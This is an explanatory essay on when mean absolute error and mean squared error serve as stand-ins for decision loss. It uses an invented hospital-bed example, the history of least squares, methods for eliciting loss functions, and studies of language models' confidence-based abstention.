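# Mean absolute error and mean squared error as stand-ins for decision loss

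## Decisions, losses and error metrics

Mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) summarise how far a set of estimates lies from the true values. Statisticians, forecasters and machine-learning researchers use them to compare methods, ranking those with smaller average error higher. Readers often want to know how much worse off they would be if they acted on one method's estimates rather than another's. That depends on what they can do and how much each outcome matters to them, and the people who publish the comparison rarely know either. They report MAE or MSE, and readers take the smaller number as a sign of better decisions. Sometimes it is, and explaining when requires a few terms from decision theory.

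### Actions and utilities

An action is something the decision-maker can do, such as opening a hospital ward or carrying an umbrella. How it turns out depends partly on facts outside the decision-maker's control, which decision theorists call the state. Action and state together fix an outcome. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. When the state is uncertain, the standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

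$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person takes action $a$.

Choosing by expected utility requires knowing how much a person prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order of preference, which is much of the reason why utility functions are hard to obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 0.6 probability of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected utility is 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unburdened. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should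 leave it at home. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which action is best, so the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely.

### Decision loss

An inference method is any procedure that turns data into an estimate or a probability distribution. Examples include a regression and a language model that answers with a number. If the estimate is $x$ and the true value is $y$, the error is $x - y$.

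Many people who receive an estimate simply act as if it were true. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls this as-if optimization and describes it as widespread in economics, where researchers usually produce the estimates and planners make the decisions. Let $a^*(x)$ be the best action when the quantity equals $x$. A person who acts on $x$ when the truth is $y$ then suffers a decision loss of

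$$L(x, y) = U(a^*(y), y) - U(a^*(x), y)$$

The first term is the utility the person would get if they knew the truth, and the second is the utility they actually get. Both terms have $y$ as the second argument because the consequences of an action depend on the truth. The estimate affects the loss only through the action it leads to. The loss is never negative, since no action gives higher utility than $a^*(y)$ when the truth is $y$.

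Most of the literature calls this quantity regret. Manski defines an action's regret in a given state as the highest welfare that any action yields in that state minus the welfare that this action yields. Taking $a^*(x)$ as the action gives the formula above. A constant added to every utility cancels in the subtraction, and changing the unit of utility multiplies every loss by the same factor. So it makes sense to report that one method's average decision loss is twice another's, but a decision loss of 3 means little without a unit.

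A wrong estimate can have a decision loss of zero. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, considers a clinician who must choose between watching a patient at risk of a disease and treating the patient aggressively. Here $y$ is the patient's probability of illness and $U$ is the patient's expected welfare. The clinician needs to know only which option has the higher expected welfare, not the exact probability. Suppose the true probability is 4 per cent, the estimate is 9 per cent, and watching is the better choice at both. The patient loses nothing, even though the estimate is more than double the true probability, because the clinician still chooses to watch. If the estimate had led the clinician to the wrong option, the patient would have lost the difference in expected welfare between the two.

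The formula needs adjusting when a method produces a full probability distribution. A person can then choose the action that maximises expected utility over that distribution, instead of acting on a single number, and the second term uses that action.

The other situation arises when researchers study the inference algorithm itself. Bayesian statisticians often cannot compute the exact distribution that their model and data imply, so they use an approximation. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) point out in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* that the decisions that look best under the approximation are typically worse than the best ones under the exact distribution. To measure how much worse, researchers compare the approximate result with the exact one, not with the truth about the world. We call the value that an estimate is compared with its reference value.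 Until a later section discusses how to choose it, the reference value is the true value.

### The error metrics

For $n$ estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of true values $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the metrics are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of MSE. If the estimates are in beds, MAE and RMSE are also in beds, while MSE is in squared beds. People report RMSE mainly because its unit is easier to read. Taking the square root preserves order, so MSE and RMSE computed on the same cases always rank methods the same way.

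A hospital is choosing between two methods of estimating how many beds it will need in each of five weeks. The data in this example are invented, and later sections will use them again.

| Week | Beds needed | Method A | Error of A | Method B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | −2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | +2 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | −2 | 40 | 0 |
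| 5 | 50 | 52 | +2 | 42 | −8 |
| **MAE** | | | **2** | | **1.6** |
| **MSE** | | | **4** | | **12.8** |
| **RMSE** | | | **2** | | **3.6** |

Method B has the lower MAE, but method A has the lower MSE, by a factor of more than three. Method A is off by two beds every week, while method B is exactly right four times and then eight beds short. MAE counts every bed of error equally, so B's total error of eight beds is better than A's total of ten. MSE gives each additional bed of error more weight than the one before. Going from an error of one bed to two adds 3 to the sum of squares, while going from seven to eight adds 15. B's single miss therefore contributes 64 to the sum, and A's five misses together contribute 20.

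Diebold and Shin (2016) generalize this in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Error Distance*. They show, under mild conditions, that for any loss that grows as the error moves away from zero in either direction, the expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the error lies beyond each distance from zero. The weight at each distance is the steepness of the loss there, so choosing a loss function amounts to choosing a set of weights. Absolute error gives every distance a weight of 1. Squared error gives distance $e$ a weight of $2e$, so the probability of an error beyond eight beds gets eight times the weight of the probability of an error beyond one.

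Diebold and Shin report that rankings by MAE and MSE often agree in practice, but not always, and that there is little theory to predict when. If both methods' errors follow normal distributions centred on zero, the rankings must agree, because the MAE is then always about 0.80 times the standard deviation. Bias alone can make them disagree. If one method's errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its MSE is 1 and its MAE is about 0.80. If another's are normal with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3, both figures are about 0.90, so it ranks better by MSE but worse by MAE. Diebold and Shin mapped such pairs numerically and found the region of disagreement small but not negligible. They conjecture that it grows when errors are skewed or extreme errors are common, which is roughly the case for method B.

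### What the formulas leave out

Mean absolute error and mean squared error depend only on the estimates and the true values, which makes them easy to report. But they don't include actions or utilities, so they cannot by themselves show which method the hospital should use.

Suppose that each week the hospital only chooses whether to open a spare ward, and that opening it is better when more than 45 beds are needed. In the first four weeks, both methods correctly lead the hospital to keep the ward shut. In week five, 50 beds are needed. A's estimate of 52 leads the hospital to open the ward, while B's estimate of 42 leads it to keep the ward shut. If opening the ward in such a week is worth 3 units of utility more than keeping it shut, B has a decision loss of 3 that week, or 0.6 on average over the five weeks, and A has none. Now suppose that opening the ward is better whenever more than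 19 beds are needed. B's underestimate of eight beds in week five becomes harmless, since 42 and 50 are both above 19. But A's estimate of 18 in week two, only two beds too low, now keeps the ward shut when the hospital should have opened it, so a hospital with this threshold would be right to prefer B even though its data are the same.

So inferring better decisions from a lower MSE requires a further assumption about the decision, for instance that the loss grows with the square of the error. Published comparisons often omit this assumption. In his 2026 critique of clinical research, Manski lists the use of accuracy measures remote from patient care among the conventions that he thinks have made the field dysfunctional. He is an economist with no medical training and calls his view a personal one, and others may well judge the field less harshly. But the formulas above are enough to show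 that a lower MSE does not by itself imply better decisions.

### How squared error became the default

Squared error came into statistics as a way of fitting equations to observations. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, in a work on the orbits of comets. When no set of values satisfies all the equations exactly, the method chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared discrepancies. According to Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, Pierre-Simon Laplace mostly minimised the expected absolute error instead, but the calculations were practicable only when the errors followed a normal distribution, and Carl Friedrich Gauss criticised him for it.

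In 1823 Gauss made the mean of the squared errors his measure of precision. According to Sheynin, his stated reason was that the square is the simplest measure of its type; two years earlier he had mentioned other advantages without spelling them out. *The Method of Least Squares*, Pulskamp's annotated list of the early proofs, records the later charge that Gauss begged the question by assuming from the start that the importance of an error varies as its square. His argument justifies least squares better than this charge suggests, since it still took work to show which estimates have the smallest mean squared error, but he only assumed that the loss from an error is proportional to its square.

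Squared error is easier to handle algebraically than absolute error. A square has a smooth derivative, so minimising a sum of squares in a linear problem means solving linear equations, while the absolute value has a kink at zero. Judging an estimator by its mean squared error was already a long-standing custom when James and Stein published *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961). More than half a century later, Diebold and Shin found that forecasters still used squared error "primarily for mathematical convenience" and treated MAE as secondary. They would like to reverse that emphasis, but their case for MAE starts from the distance between a method's distribution of errors and that of a perfect forecaster, a distance that also involves no action or utility.

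From 1939 on, Abraham Wald developed a theory of statistical decisions. He studied rules that map data to actions and judged each rule by its expected loss across possible samples, in every possible state of the world. This calculation requires stating the loss first. Economists admired the theory but mostly did not use it, as Manski recounts in the 2019 paper. Trygve Haavelmo recommended it for prediction in 1944 but warned in the same chapter of "considerable mathematical problems and heavy algebra". In 1953 Tjalling Koopmans and William Hood described estimates as "raw materials" for a wide variety of later prediction problems. Most researchers still treat estimates this way, and an estimate meant for many unknown users cannot be tailored to one user's loss.

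Later work applying Wald's theory to prediction concentrated on squared loss. Under squared loss, the regret of a prediction rule equals its MSE as an estimate of the average outcome, so MSE is a decision loss, but only because the decision's loss is itself squared. For other decisions, someone has to specify the utility function, and as far as Manski is aware, Wald never addressed how a decision-maker might do so.

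## What to find out about the decision first

People who compare inference methods seldom have a utility function, often because there is no single decision-maker to ask. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, describes environmental science as a field where many stakeholders ask many questions. One rainfall forecast may reach a farmer, an insurer and the operator of a dam, who each lose something different when it is wrong. A statistical office that publishes population estimates also cannot know every decision people will base on them over the next ten years.

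Even a single, willing decision-maker is hard to question. Decision theorists use the term elicitation for finding out someone's utility function by asking questions or studying past choices. Bontempi (2023), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, counts elicitation among the major obstacles to using decision analysis on real problems. In medicine, for example, how bad it is to miss a heart attack depends on ethical, religious and personal considerations, and changes over time. People also give inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions. A patient might rate life with a chronic illness at 70, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 100, and then refuse a cure that carries a 5 per cent risk of death. If the ratings were utilities, the patient should accept any risk below 30 per cent. Resolving such conflicts takes more interviews, which researchers comparing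 algorithms have rarely planned for.

### Whether to ask at all

Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, defended generic metrics in forecasting competitions, where organisers score many methods on the same data. They argued that matching the loss used to fit a model to the loss used to evaluate it was impractical, because any single forecast has too many uses. They also argued that there was little evidence that matching would change how the methods compared.

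Their second finding is a problem for MSE in particular. The Makridakis Competition covered 1,001 time series, and good performance on MSE came entirely from a small number of them, because a series with values in the millions produces far larger squared errors than one with values in the tens. Their evidence on matching is about how forecasters fit their models, so it doesn't show whether two users with different losses would prefer the same method. The hospital in the previous section, for example, preferred method A or method B depending on when it was worth opening a ward.

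Dennis Lindley took the opposite view in 1953. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (Coleman, 2025) quotes his reading of Wald, which is that a statistician can answer a problem only in close cooperation with the questioner, who makes the decisions and shares their consequences. This is good advice for a consultant with one client, but the organiser of a public benchmark has thousands of readers and no questioner, and can at best state which kinds of decision the chosen metric suits. When the user is within reach, discussing the decision is still worthwhile, even if other people will use the predictions differently.

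### Estimating a loss function from answers

Coleman, who began this work at the US Census Bureau, sets out a procedure for such a conversation. He had in mind estimates for many places at once, such as the population of every county. For an estimate $x$ and a true value $y$, he assumes a loss of the form

$$L(x, y) = |x - y|^p \, y^q$$

The exponent $p$ controls how fast the loss grows with the error, and $q$ controls how it changes with the size of the true value. Absolute error has $p = 1$, squared error has $p = 2$, and both have $q = 0$. Coleman wants $q$ to be negative, because an error of 500 people is serious in a town of 1,000 and trivial in a city of 1,000,000. He also wants $p + q$ to be positive, so that the same percentage error produces a larger loss in a larger place.

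The analyst first asks someone knowledgeable, often the decision-maker, what range of true values could reasonably occur and what range of errors is plausible at each. The analyst then chooses several true values across the range and several errors for each, with enough pairs to give reliable results but not so many that they overwhelm the person answering. For each pair, the decision-maker rates how acceptable the error is, from 0 per cent (completely unacceptable) to 100 per cent (completely accurate). The loss is 100 minus the rating. The analyst discards any pair rated 0, because a larger error could not be rated any lower.

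Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight-line relationship, which ordinary linear regression can fit:

$$\log L = a + p \log |x - y| + q \log y + u$$

The constant $a$ only sets the unit of loss, and $u$ is the part of each answer that the formula does not explain. If the decision-maker rates a non-zero error at 100 per cent, its loss is zero, which has no logarithm, so the analyst drops the pair or substitutes a small positive loss.

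Suppose the manager of our hospital gives these invented answers:

| Beds needed | Error in beds | Acceptability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 60% | 40 |
| 40 | 4 | 80% | 20 |

At ten beds, doubling the error quadruples the loss, so $p = 2$. With the error held at four, quadrupling the need halves the loss, so $q = -0.5$. The sum is 1.5, which meets Coleman's condition that $p + q$ be positive. Three answers are only enough to set the parameters, so the analyst needs more to test the formula. It predicts a loss of 80, or 20 per cent acceptability, for an error of eight beds when the hospital needs 40. An answer far from that would suggest that the formula is wrong for this manager. If the formula passes the test, the average loss over the five weeks is 6.5 for method A and 14.3 for method B. MSE also favours A, but by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.2, because B's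 one large error came in the week of greatest need, when this manager minds an error less.

The procedure has weaknesses, some of which Coleman acknowledges. The formula treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but he concedes that for William Tell, an arrow an inch above the apple is a far better miss than one an inch below. A forecaster can also choose parameters that make their own estimates look better, so Coleman would restrict the procedure to disinterested parties. This restriction is in some tension with Lindley's demand for someone who shares the consequences, but a user who bears the consequences of errors and has no stake in which method comes out best would satisfy both.

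A more basic problem is that the questions never mention an action. A manager whose only choice is whether to open a ward could still give smooth, sensible-looking ratings, and the fitted formula would then describe the manager's feelings about errors instead of the decision loss. The calculation also assumes that the step from 100 to 80 per cent represents as large a loss as the step from 60 to 40, which may not be true.

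Coleman expects decision-makers in one organisation to give similar answers, but those in different organisations may disagree widely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for merging individual preferences into one can meet a short list of weak conditions. One way round this is to try several loss functions and see whether they rank the methods the same way (covered in a later section).

### Inferring a loss from past forecasts

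An observer can use past behaviour, instead of hypothetical questions, to infer how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose an underestimate is three times as bad for a forecaster as an overestimate of the same size. The forecaster does best by aiming high enough that the outcome falls below the forecast three times out of four. An observer who sees that pattern can work out the three-to-one ratio.

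Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, built an estimator on this idea. In its simpler version, the forecaster's loss is

$$L(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y - x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1 - \alpha)\,(x - y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is absolute error up to a change of unit. With $\alpha = 0.75$, an underestimate gives three times the loss of an equally large overestimate. In the most basic case, the estimate of $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast. The full estimator also uses facts the forecaster knew at the time, such as the previous year's error. If the forecaster used those facts well, they won't help predict whether the outcome will fall above or below the forecast. The estimate is the $\alpha$ that comes closest to meeting all these conditions, and a further test checks whether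 any $\alpha$ meets them well enough. Older tests of whether forecasters are rational assumed squared error. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that those tests can hardly tell an irrational forecaster from one with an asymmetric loss.

The 2002 paper applies the method to budget forecasts for the G7 economies from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were too pessimistic in at least 15 years out of 20. For all four countries, the estimates of $\alpha$ that used extra information were 0.25 or lower. On this reading, predicting too small a deficit was at least three times as bad for the IMF as predicting too large a one. The tests rejected rationality in 36 cases under symmetric loss and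 in seven when $\alpha$ was free to vary. Some of that drop is automatic, since a free parameter makes any set of forecasts easier to explain, and the economists who wrote the paper urge caution because the samples are so small.

The estimated loss is the forecaster's, and the forecaster's fear of political embarrassment may have little to do with how much an error harms a reader. *Government Forecasts of Budget Balances Under Asymmetric Loss*, a study of 15 European governments, finds that the implied losses differ between countries and become more asymmetric at longer horizons and before parliamentary elections. The estimate of $\alpha$ also depends on which past facts the analyst uses, and *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) treats that choice as essential to an accurate estimate.

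Even a precise estimate of $\alpha$ leaves most of the loss function unknown. Under the loss above, the best forecast is a quantile, the value that the outcome falls below with probability $\alpha$. *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions* (Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz, 2019) shows that replacing $x$ and $y$ in the formula by their cubes, or by any other increasing function, leaves the best forecast unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.5$, every such forecaster reports the median, yet an error of +1 or −1 would cause them different losses. The paper re-estimates $\alpha$ for the IMF's forecasts of the French deficit from 1980 to 2000, using five members of this family. The estimates range from 0.33 to 0.46, and none differs significantly from 0.5 at the 5 per cent level. Losses that are asymmetric in either direction could explain the same forecasts. It is safe to conclude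 that $\alpha$ indicates roughly which quantile the forecaster reports. Concluding more requires knowing enough about the decision to argue that the loss depends only on the error, and not on the level of the outcome.

*On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences* (Lieli and Stinchcombe, 2012) shows that an observer with unlimited data could, in principle, work out almost any continuous loss function from the forecasts, except for its unit. But the observer must know the probability distribution behind each forecast, and those distributions must vary enormously. If they are always symmetric, a forecaster who minimises squared error and one who minimises absolute error will publish the same numbers. With yes-or-no forecasts, the observer can recover only the cut-off, the probability at which the forecaster switches from no to yes. Someone who predicts rain at 35 per cent and no rain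 at 25 per cent has a cut-off between the two. This is enough for a user facing the same choice, because the cut-off determines the ratio of the losses from the two possible errors, and that ratio determines the best action.

### When the stated costs are wrong

A utility function obtained by either route will contain errors, and Bontempi studied how much they matter. His model has two possible states and two actions. For example, a bank must either block a payment or let it through. Letting a fraud through costs 0.3 and blocking a genuine payment costs 0.5. If the probability of fraud is 95 per cent, the expected loss is 0.025 from blocking the payment and 0.285 from letting it through. A bank that misjudges the costs or the probability badly enough will pick the wrong action, making its expected loss more than eleven times as large. The average harm from misjudgement is the chance of picking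 the wrong action multiplied by the gap between the two expected losses.

Bontempi gave the costs and the probability equal standard errors and found that errors in the costs often did more harm than errors in the probability. In some cases, typically when one state was much more likely than the other, cost errors raised the expected loss to three times the optimum. Simulations over a range of costs and probabilities largely confirmed the pattern.

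The comparison depends on the unit, however. Multiplying both costs by ten changes no decision, but a standard error of 0.1 would then be small for the costs and still large for the probability. So wrong costs can do more harm than wrong probabilities, depending on how well people know each. An analyst who elicits costs should at least vary them within a believable range and see whether the preferred method changes.

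### Questions short of a full utility function

Many people who cannot state a utility function can still describe their decision, and a few plain questions about it are often enough to tell which metric, if any, is suitable.

- Can the user adjust the action by degrees, or is it yes or no? A hospital that hires nurses by the shift can respond to almost any change in the estimate. One that can only open or close a ward will do the same thing under most estimates. Squared error suits many adjustable actions, and absolute error suits those whose cost is proportional to the mistake.
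- If the action is yes or no, does the user know the cut-off? A manager may be unable to put a number on a patient left waiting in a corridor and still know that the ward should open above 45 beds. The analyst can then score the decisions directly. MAE and MSE are more useful when the cut-off is unknown or differs between users.
- Do overestimates and underestimates cost the same? An example helps: if the hospital will need 100 beds, would the manager rather read 90 or 110? Cressie considers asymmetric losses key to environmental decisions, and an official deciding whether to evacuate a town would usually rather overestimate a flood than underestimate it. A strong preference counts against both metrics, since neither takes account of the direction of an error.
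- Does the same error cost more at some levels than at others? Coleman invents six areas with populations from 100 to 100,000. One set of estimates is 2 per cent off everywhere. Another halves the errors in the five larger areas but is 10 per cent off in the smallest. The average percentage error rises from 2 to 2.5, while the average of the squared error divided by the population falls from 11.08 to 2.9. The user has to say how much the small area matters before anyone can call one set better, and the answer determines how to weight the errors.
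- Will the user rank several options and take the best? Someone choosing the cheapest of five suppliers loses nothing if every estimate is 20 per cent too high. MAE and MSE would both look terrible, so a ranking decision needs a measure based on the option chosen.

### Whether the user acts on the estimate

All of this assumes that the estimate affects what the user does. The planners in Manski's account of as-if optimization treat estimates as true, but other people add a safety margin, follow a habit or overrule the number. Comparing the last dozen estimates with the actions that followed is more reliable than asking users how they use the estimates. If a manager always adds five beds, the analyst should add five to each estimate before calculating the loss.

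The same check applies to software that both produces an estimate and acts on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten language models, the newest from December 2025. Each model could answer a question or abstain, and had to state how confident it was. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and abstaining scored 0. The prompt gave the penalty, which ranged up to 100. A model with confidence $c$ gains on average by answering only if

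$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when it is at least 91 per cent confident. The models answered almost everything whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if an outside program had applied the formula to its stated confidence. The table covers the four models with the lowest MSE between stated confidence and correctness on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Each score is divided by $1 + \lambda$, then averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

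| Model | MSE of stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the formula decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.332 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.424 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.485 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.516 | −0.537 | −0.087 |

Of the four models, GPT-5-nano has the lowest MSE but the worst score when it decides for itself whether to answer. It expressed considerable doubt but answered anyway, so its better estimates of its own reliability didn't improve its score. When the formula decides, GPT-5-nano has the best score. The sample was small, at 128 questions for each penalty, and the formula's gains were much smaller on an easier set of science questions.

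Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured the confidence of four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty or topic did, and stated confidence added information beyond the probabilities the models gave to their answers. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it made the model abstain less often, and lowering it made the model abstain more often.

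Differences between the experiments may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kumaran and colleagues urged caution in the prompt and left out a fifth model because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions. When they varied how confident a model had to be before answering, they told the models the threshold, and the models adjusted. In the other study, the models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. A model's confidence can therefore influence whether it answers, even if the model doesn't become more careful as the penalty for mistakes rises. Anyone who deploys such a model can calculate the threshold separately and apply it to the model's stated confidence. A lower MSE in that confidence is then more likely to improve the decisions.

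## Squared error for decisions that adjust smoothly

A hospital that hires nurses by the shift can staff 38, 39 or 40 beds. If it needs 40 and staffs 39, it loses very little, because the fortieth bed was barely worth its cost. If it staffs 32, it also goes without beds that were worth much more than they cost. Doubling the shortfall therefore more than doubles the loss, and for small errors roughly quadruples it. This is the main argument for using squared error as a stand-in for decision loss.

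### Where the square comes from

Let $U(a, y)$ be the utility of action $a$ when the true value is $y$, and suppose that $a$ can take any value in a range. If we plot utility against the action, the best action $a^*(y)$ is at the top of a hill, where the slope $U_a$ is zero. A small step away from the top therefore loses almost nothing at first, and the loss then depends on how sharply the hill curves. The second derivative $U_{aa}$, which is negative at a peak, measures the curvature:

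$$U(a^*(y), y) - U(a, y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,|U_{aa}|\,(a - a^*(y))^2$$

We also need to know how far a wrong estimate moves the action. When $y$ rises by one unit, the slope at the old action changes by $U_{ay}$, so the old action is no longer at the top. Each unit by which the person moves the action changes the slope by $U_{aa}$. To get back to a slope of zero, they have to move it by $U_{ay}/|U_{aa}|$. Someone who acts on the estimate $x$ therefore misses the best action by about

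$$a^*(x) - a^*(y) \approx \frac{U_{ay}}{|U_{aa}|}\,(x - y)$$

Putting this into the first formula gives the decision loss:

$$L(x, y) \approx c(y)\,(x - y)^2 \qquad \text{where} \qquad c(y) = \frac{U_{ay}^2}{2\,|U_{aa}|}$$

For the hospital, $U_{ay}$ is how much more an extra staffed bed is worth when one more patient needs a bed. If it were zero, the estimate would not affect the best action and errors would cause no loss. $|U_{aa}|$ is how quickly the value of an extra bed falls as more beds are staffed. A larger $|U_{aa}|$ increases the loss from any given staffing mistake, but it also makes the hospital adjust its staffing less in response to the estimate. The second effect is stronger because the loss depends on the square of the adjustment, so a larger $|U_{aa}|$ reduces the loss overall.

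*On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) also presents squared loss as a second-order approximation to the true decision loss. When that loss is measured in money, the paper interprets it as the most a decision-maker would pay to learn the right decision before acting.

### Two utility functions that recommend the same actions

Suppose that utility is

$$U(a, y) = ya - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$$

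For example, $y$ could be the price of a product, $a$ the quantity that a factory makes, and $a^2/2$ the cost of making it. The slope is $y - a$, so the best action is $a = y$. Acting on $x$ then loses

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \left(yx - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - y)^2$$

This is exactly half the squared error, however large the error is. We will call this the quadratic utility.

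Now suppose instead that utility is

$$U(a, y) = y \ln a - a$$

Here $a$ could be the number of beds that the hospital staffs, at a cost of 1 each. The logarithm means that each additional bed does less good than the one before, and the benefit is larger when the hospital needs more beds. The slope is $y/a - 1$, so the best action is again $a = y$. But the loss is now

$$L(x, y) = y \ln\frac{y}{x} - (y - x) \approx \frac{(x - y)^2}{2y}$$

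The approximation follows from the general formula because $U_{ay}$ and $|U_{aa}|$ both equal $1/y$ at the best action. With this logarithmic utility, staffing two beds too many causes a loss of 0.177 when the hospital needs 10 beds and 0.039 when it needs 50, so the loss is about 4.5 times as large at 10 beds.

The table shows both utilities for the bed data from the first section, where A is always two beds off and B's only error is a shortfall of eight beds in week five.

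| Week | Beds needed | Quadratic: A | Quadratic: B | Logarithmic: A | Logarithmic: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0.052 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 32 | 0.039 | 0.718 |
| **Average** | | **2** | **6.4** | **0.088** | **0.144** |

The two utilities have different units, so A and B can be compared only within each utility. Method A is better under both, as it is under MSE. But B's average loss is 3.2 times A's under the quadratic utility and only 1.6 times A's under the logarithmic one, because B made its large error in the week when errors reduced that utility least.

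The coefficient can vary even more when the estimate is a probability. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) compares squared error with logarithmic loss, a common way of scoring probabilities. Squared error has constant curvature, but the curvature of logarithmic loss at a true probability $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at 50 per cent and about 101 at 1 per cent. Under logarithmic loss, an estimate one percentage point too high adds about 16 times as much loss at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent. For someone with that loss, MSE could be low despite serious errors about rare events.

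### When the approximation is accurate

The approximation works best when errors are small. Under the logarithmic utility, B's shortfall of eight beds produces a loss of 0.718, while the approximation gives 0.64. Eight beds too many would have produced a loss of 0.579. The approximation gives the same loss for overestimates and underestimates of equal size, which is nearly right for small errors. At 50 beds, the loss from being two short is only about 5 per cent greater than the loss from being two over.

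That near-symmetry depends on utility being smooth. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, gives the example of arriving at the airport ten minutes early or ten minutes late. Utility drops suddenly when the gate closes, so the approximation does not work for someone who aims to arrive just in time, even if the errors are small.

The best action must also lie inside the range of possible actions, not at its edge. Suppose the hospital has the quadratic utility but only 45 beds. In week five it needs 50, so its best action is to staff all 45. Any estimate above 45 leads to that action and causes no loss. B's estimate of 42 leaves three available beds unstaffed. At 45 beds, utility is still rising by 5 per bed, so the loss is 5 × 3 + 3²/2 = 19.5. For a small shortfall, the linear term would be much larger than the squared term, and the loss would be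 almost proportional to the number of unstaffed beds.

Even when all this holds, the coefficient $c(y)$ may differ from case to case. MSE gives every case the same coefficient, which is the most important objection to squared error.

### Granger and Machina's objection

In *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, Granger and Machina (2006) derive preferences from loss functions. They conclude that squared error implies "highly restrictive and not particularly realistic" preferences, and that the usual local quadratic approximation does not justify using squared error.

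It takes two lines to find the utility functions that give a loss of exactly $k$ times the squared error. Let $f(y)$ be the utility of the best action at $y$, and let $g(a)$ be the true value at which action $a$ is best. Then

$$U(a^*(x), y) = f(y) - k\,(y - x)^2$$

$$U(a, y) = f(y) - k\,(y - g(a))^2$$

The first line rearranges the definition of decision loss, and the second substitutes $a$ for $a^*(x)$ and $g(a)$ for $x$. No action can be best at two different values, because mistaking one for the other would then cause no decision loss. So every action that an estimate could lead to must have a utility of this form. The quadratic utility has this form, with $f(y) = y^2/2$, $k = 1/2$ and $g(a) = a$, but the logarithmic utility does not.

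This form is hard to satisfy. The loss must depend only on the gap between the true value and the value that the action suits. A hospital that staffs 20 beds when it needs 10 must lose exactly as much as one that staffs 110 when it needs 100, or one that staffs 10 when it needs 20. Doubling the gap must always quadruple the loss, even if the hospital could limit the damage from a large shortfall by sending patients elsewhere. The form also depends on the scale of measurement. If squared error is exactly right for the number of beds, it cannot also be exactly right for its logarithm. Granger thinks it implausible to use the same loss function for a quantity and its logarithm, although he says that published work commonly does so.

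The local approximation does not remove these restrictions, because its coefficient can vary with the true value. Under the logarithmic utility, $c(y)$ is 1/20 at 10 beds and 1/100 at 50, but MSE requires the same coefficient at both. Smaller errors make the approximation more accurate at each value but do not bring the coefficients closer together.

A single coefficient is more defensible when all the true values are close together. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, note that economists who study optimal policy routinely use quadratic losses, derived as a second-order approximation to household welfare. One set of coefficients may be good enough if the economy stays near the point of approximation. Even so, Kitagawa and Martinalli call quadratic loss "a tractable benchmark rather than a methodological requirement". A hospital whose needs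 range from 10 to 50 beds has less reason to assume a constant coefficient.

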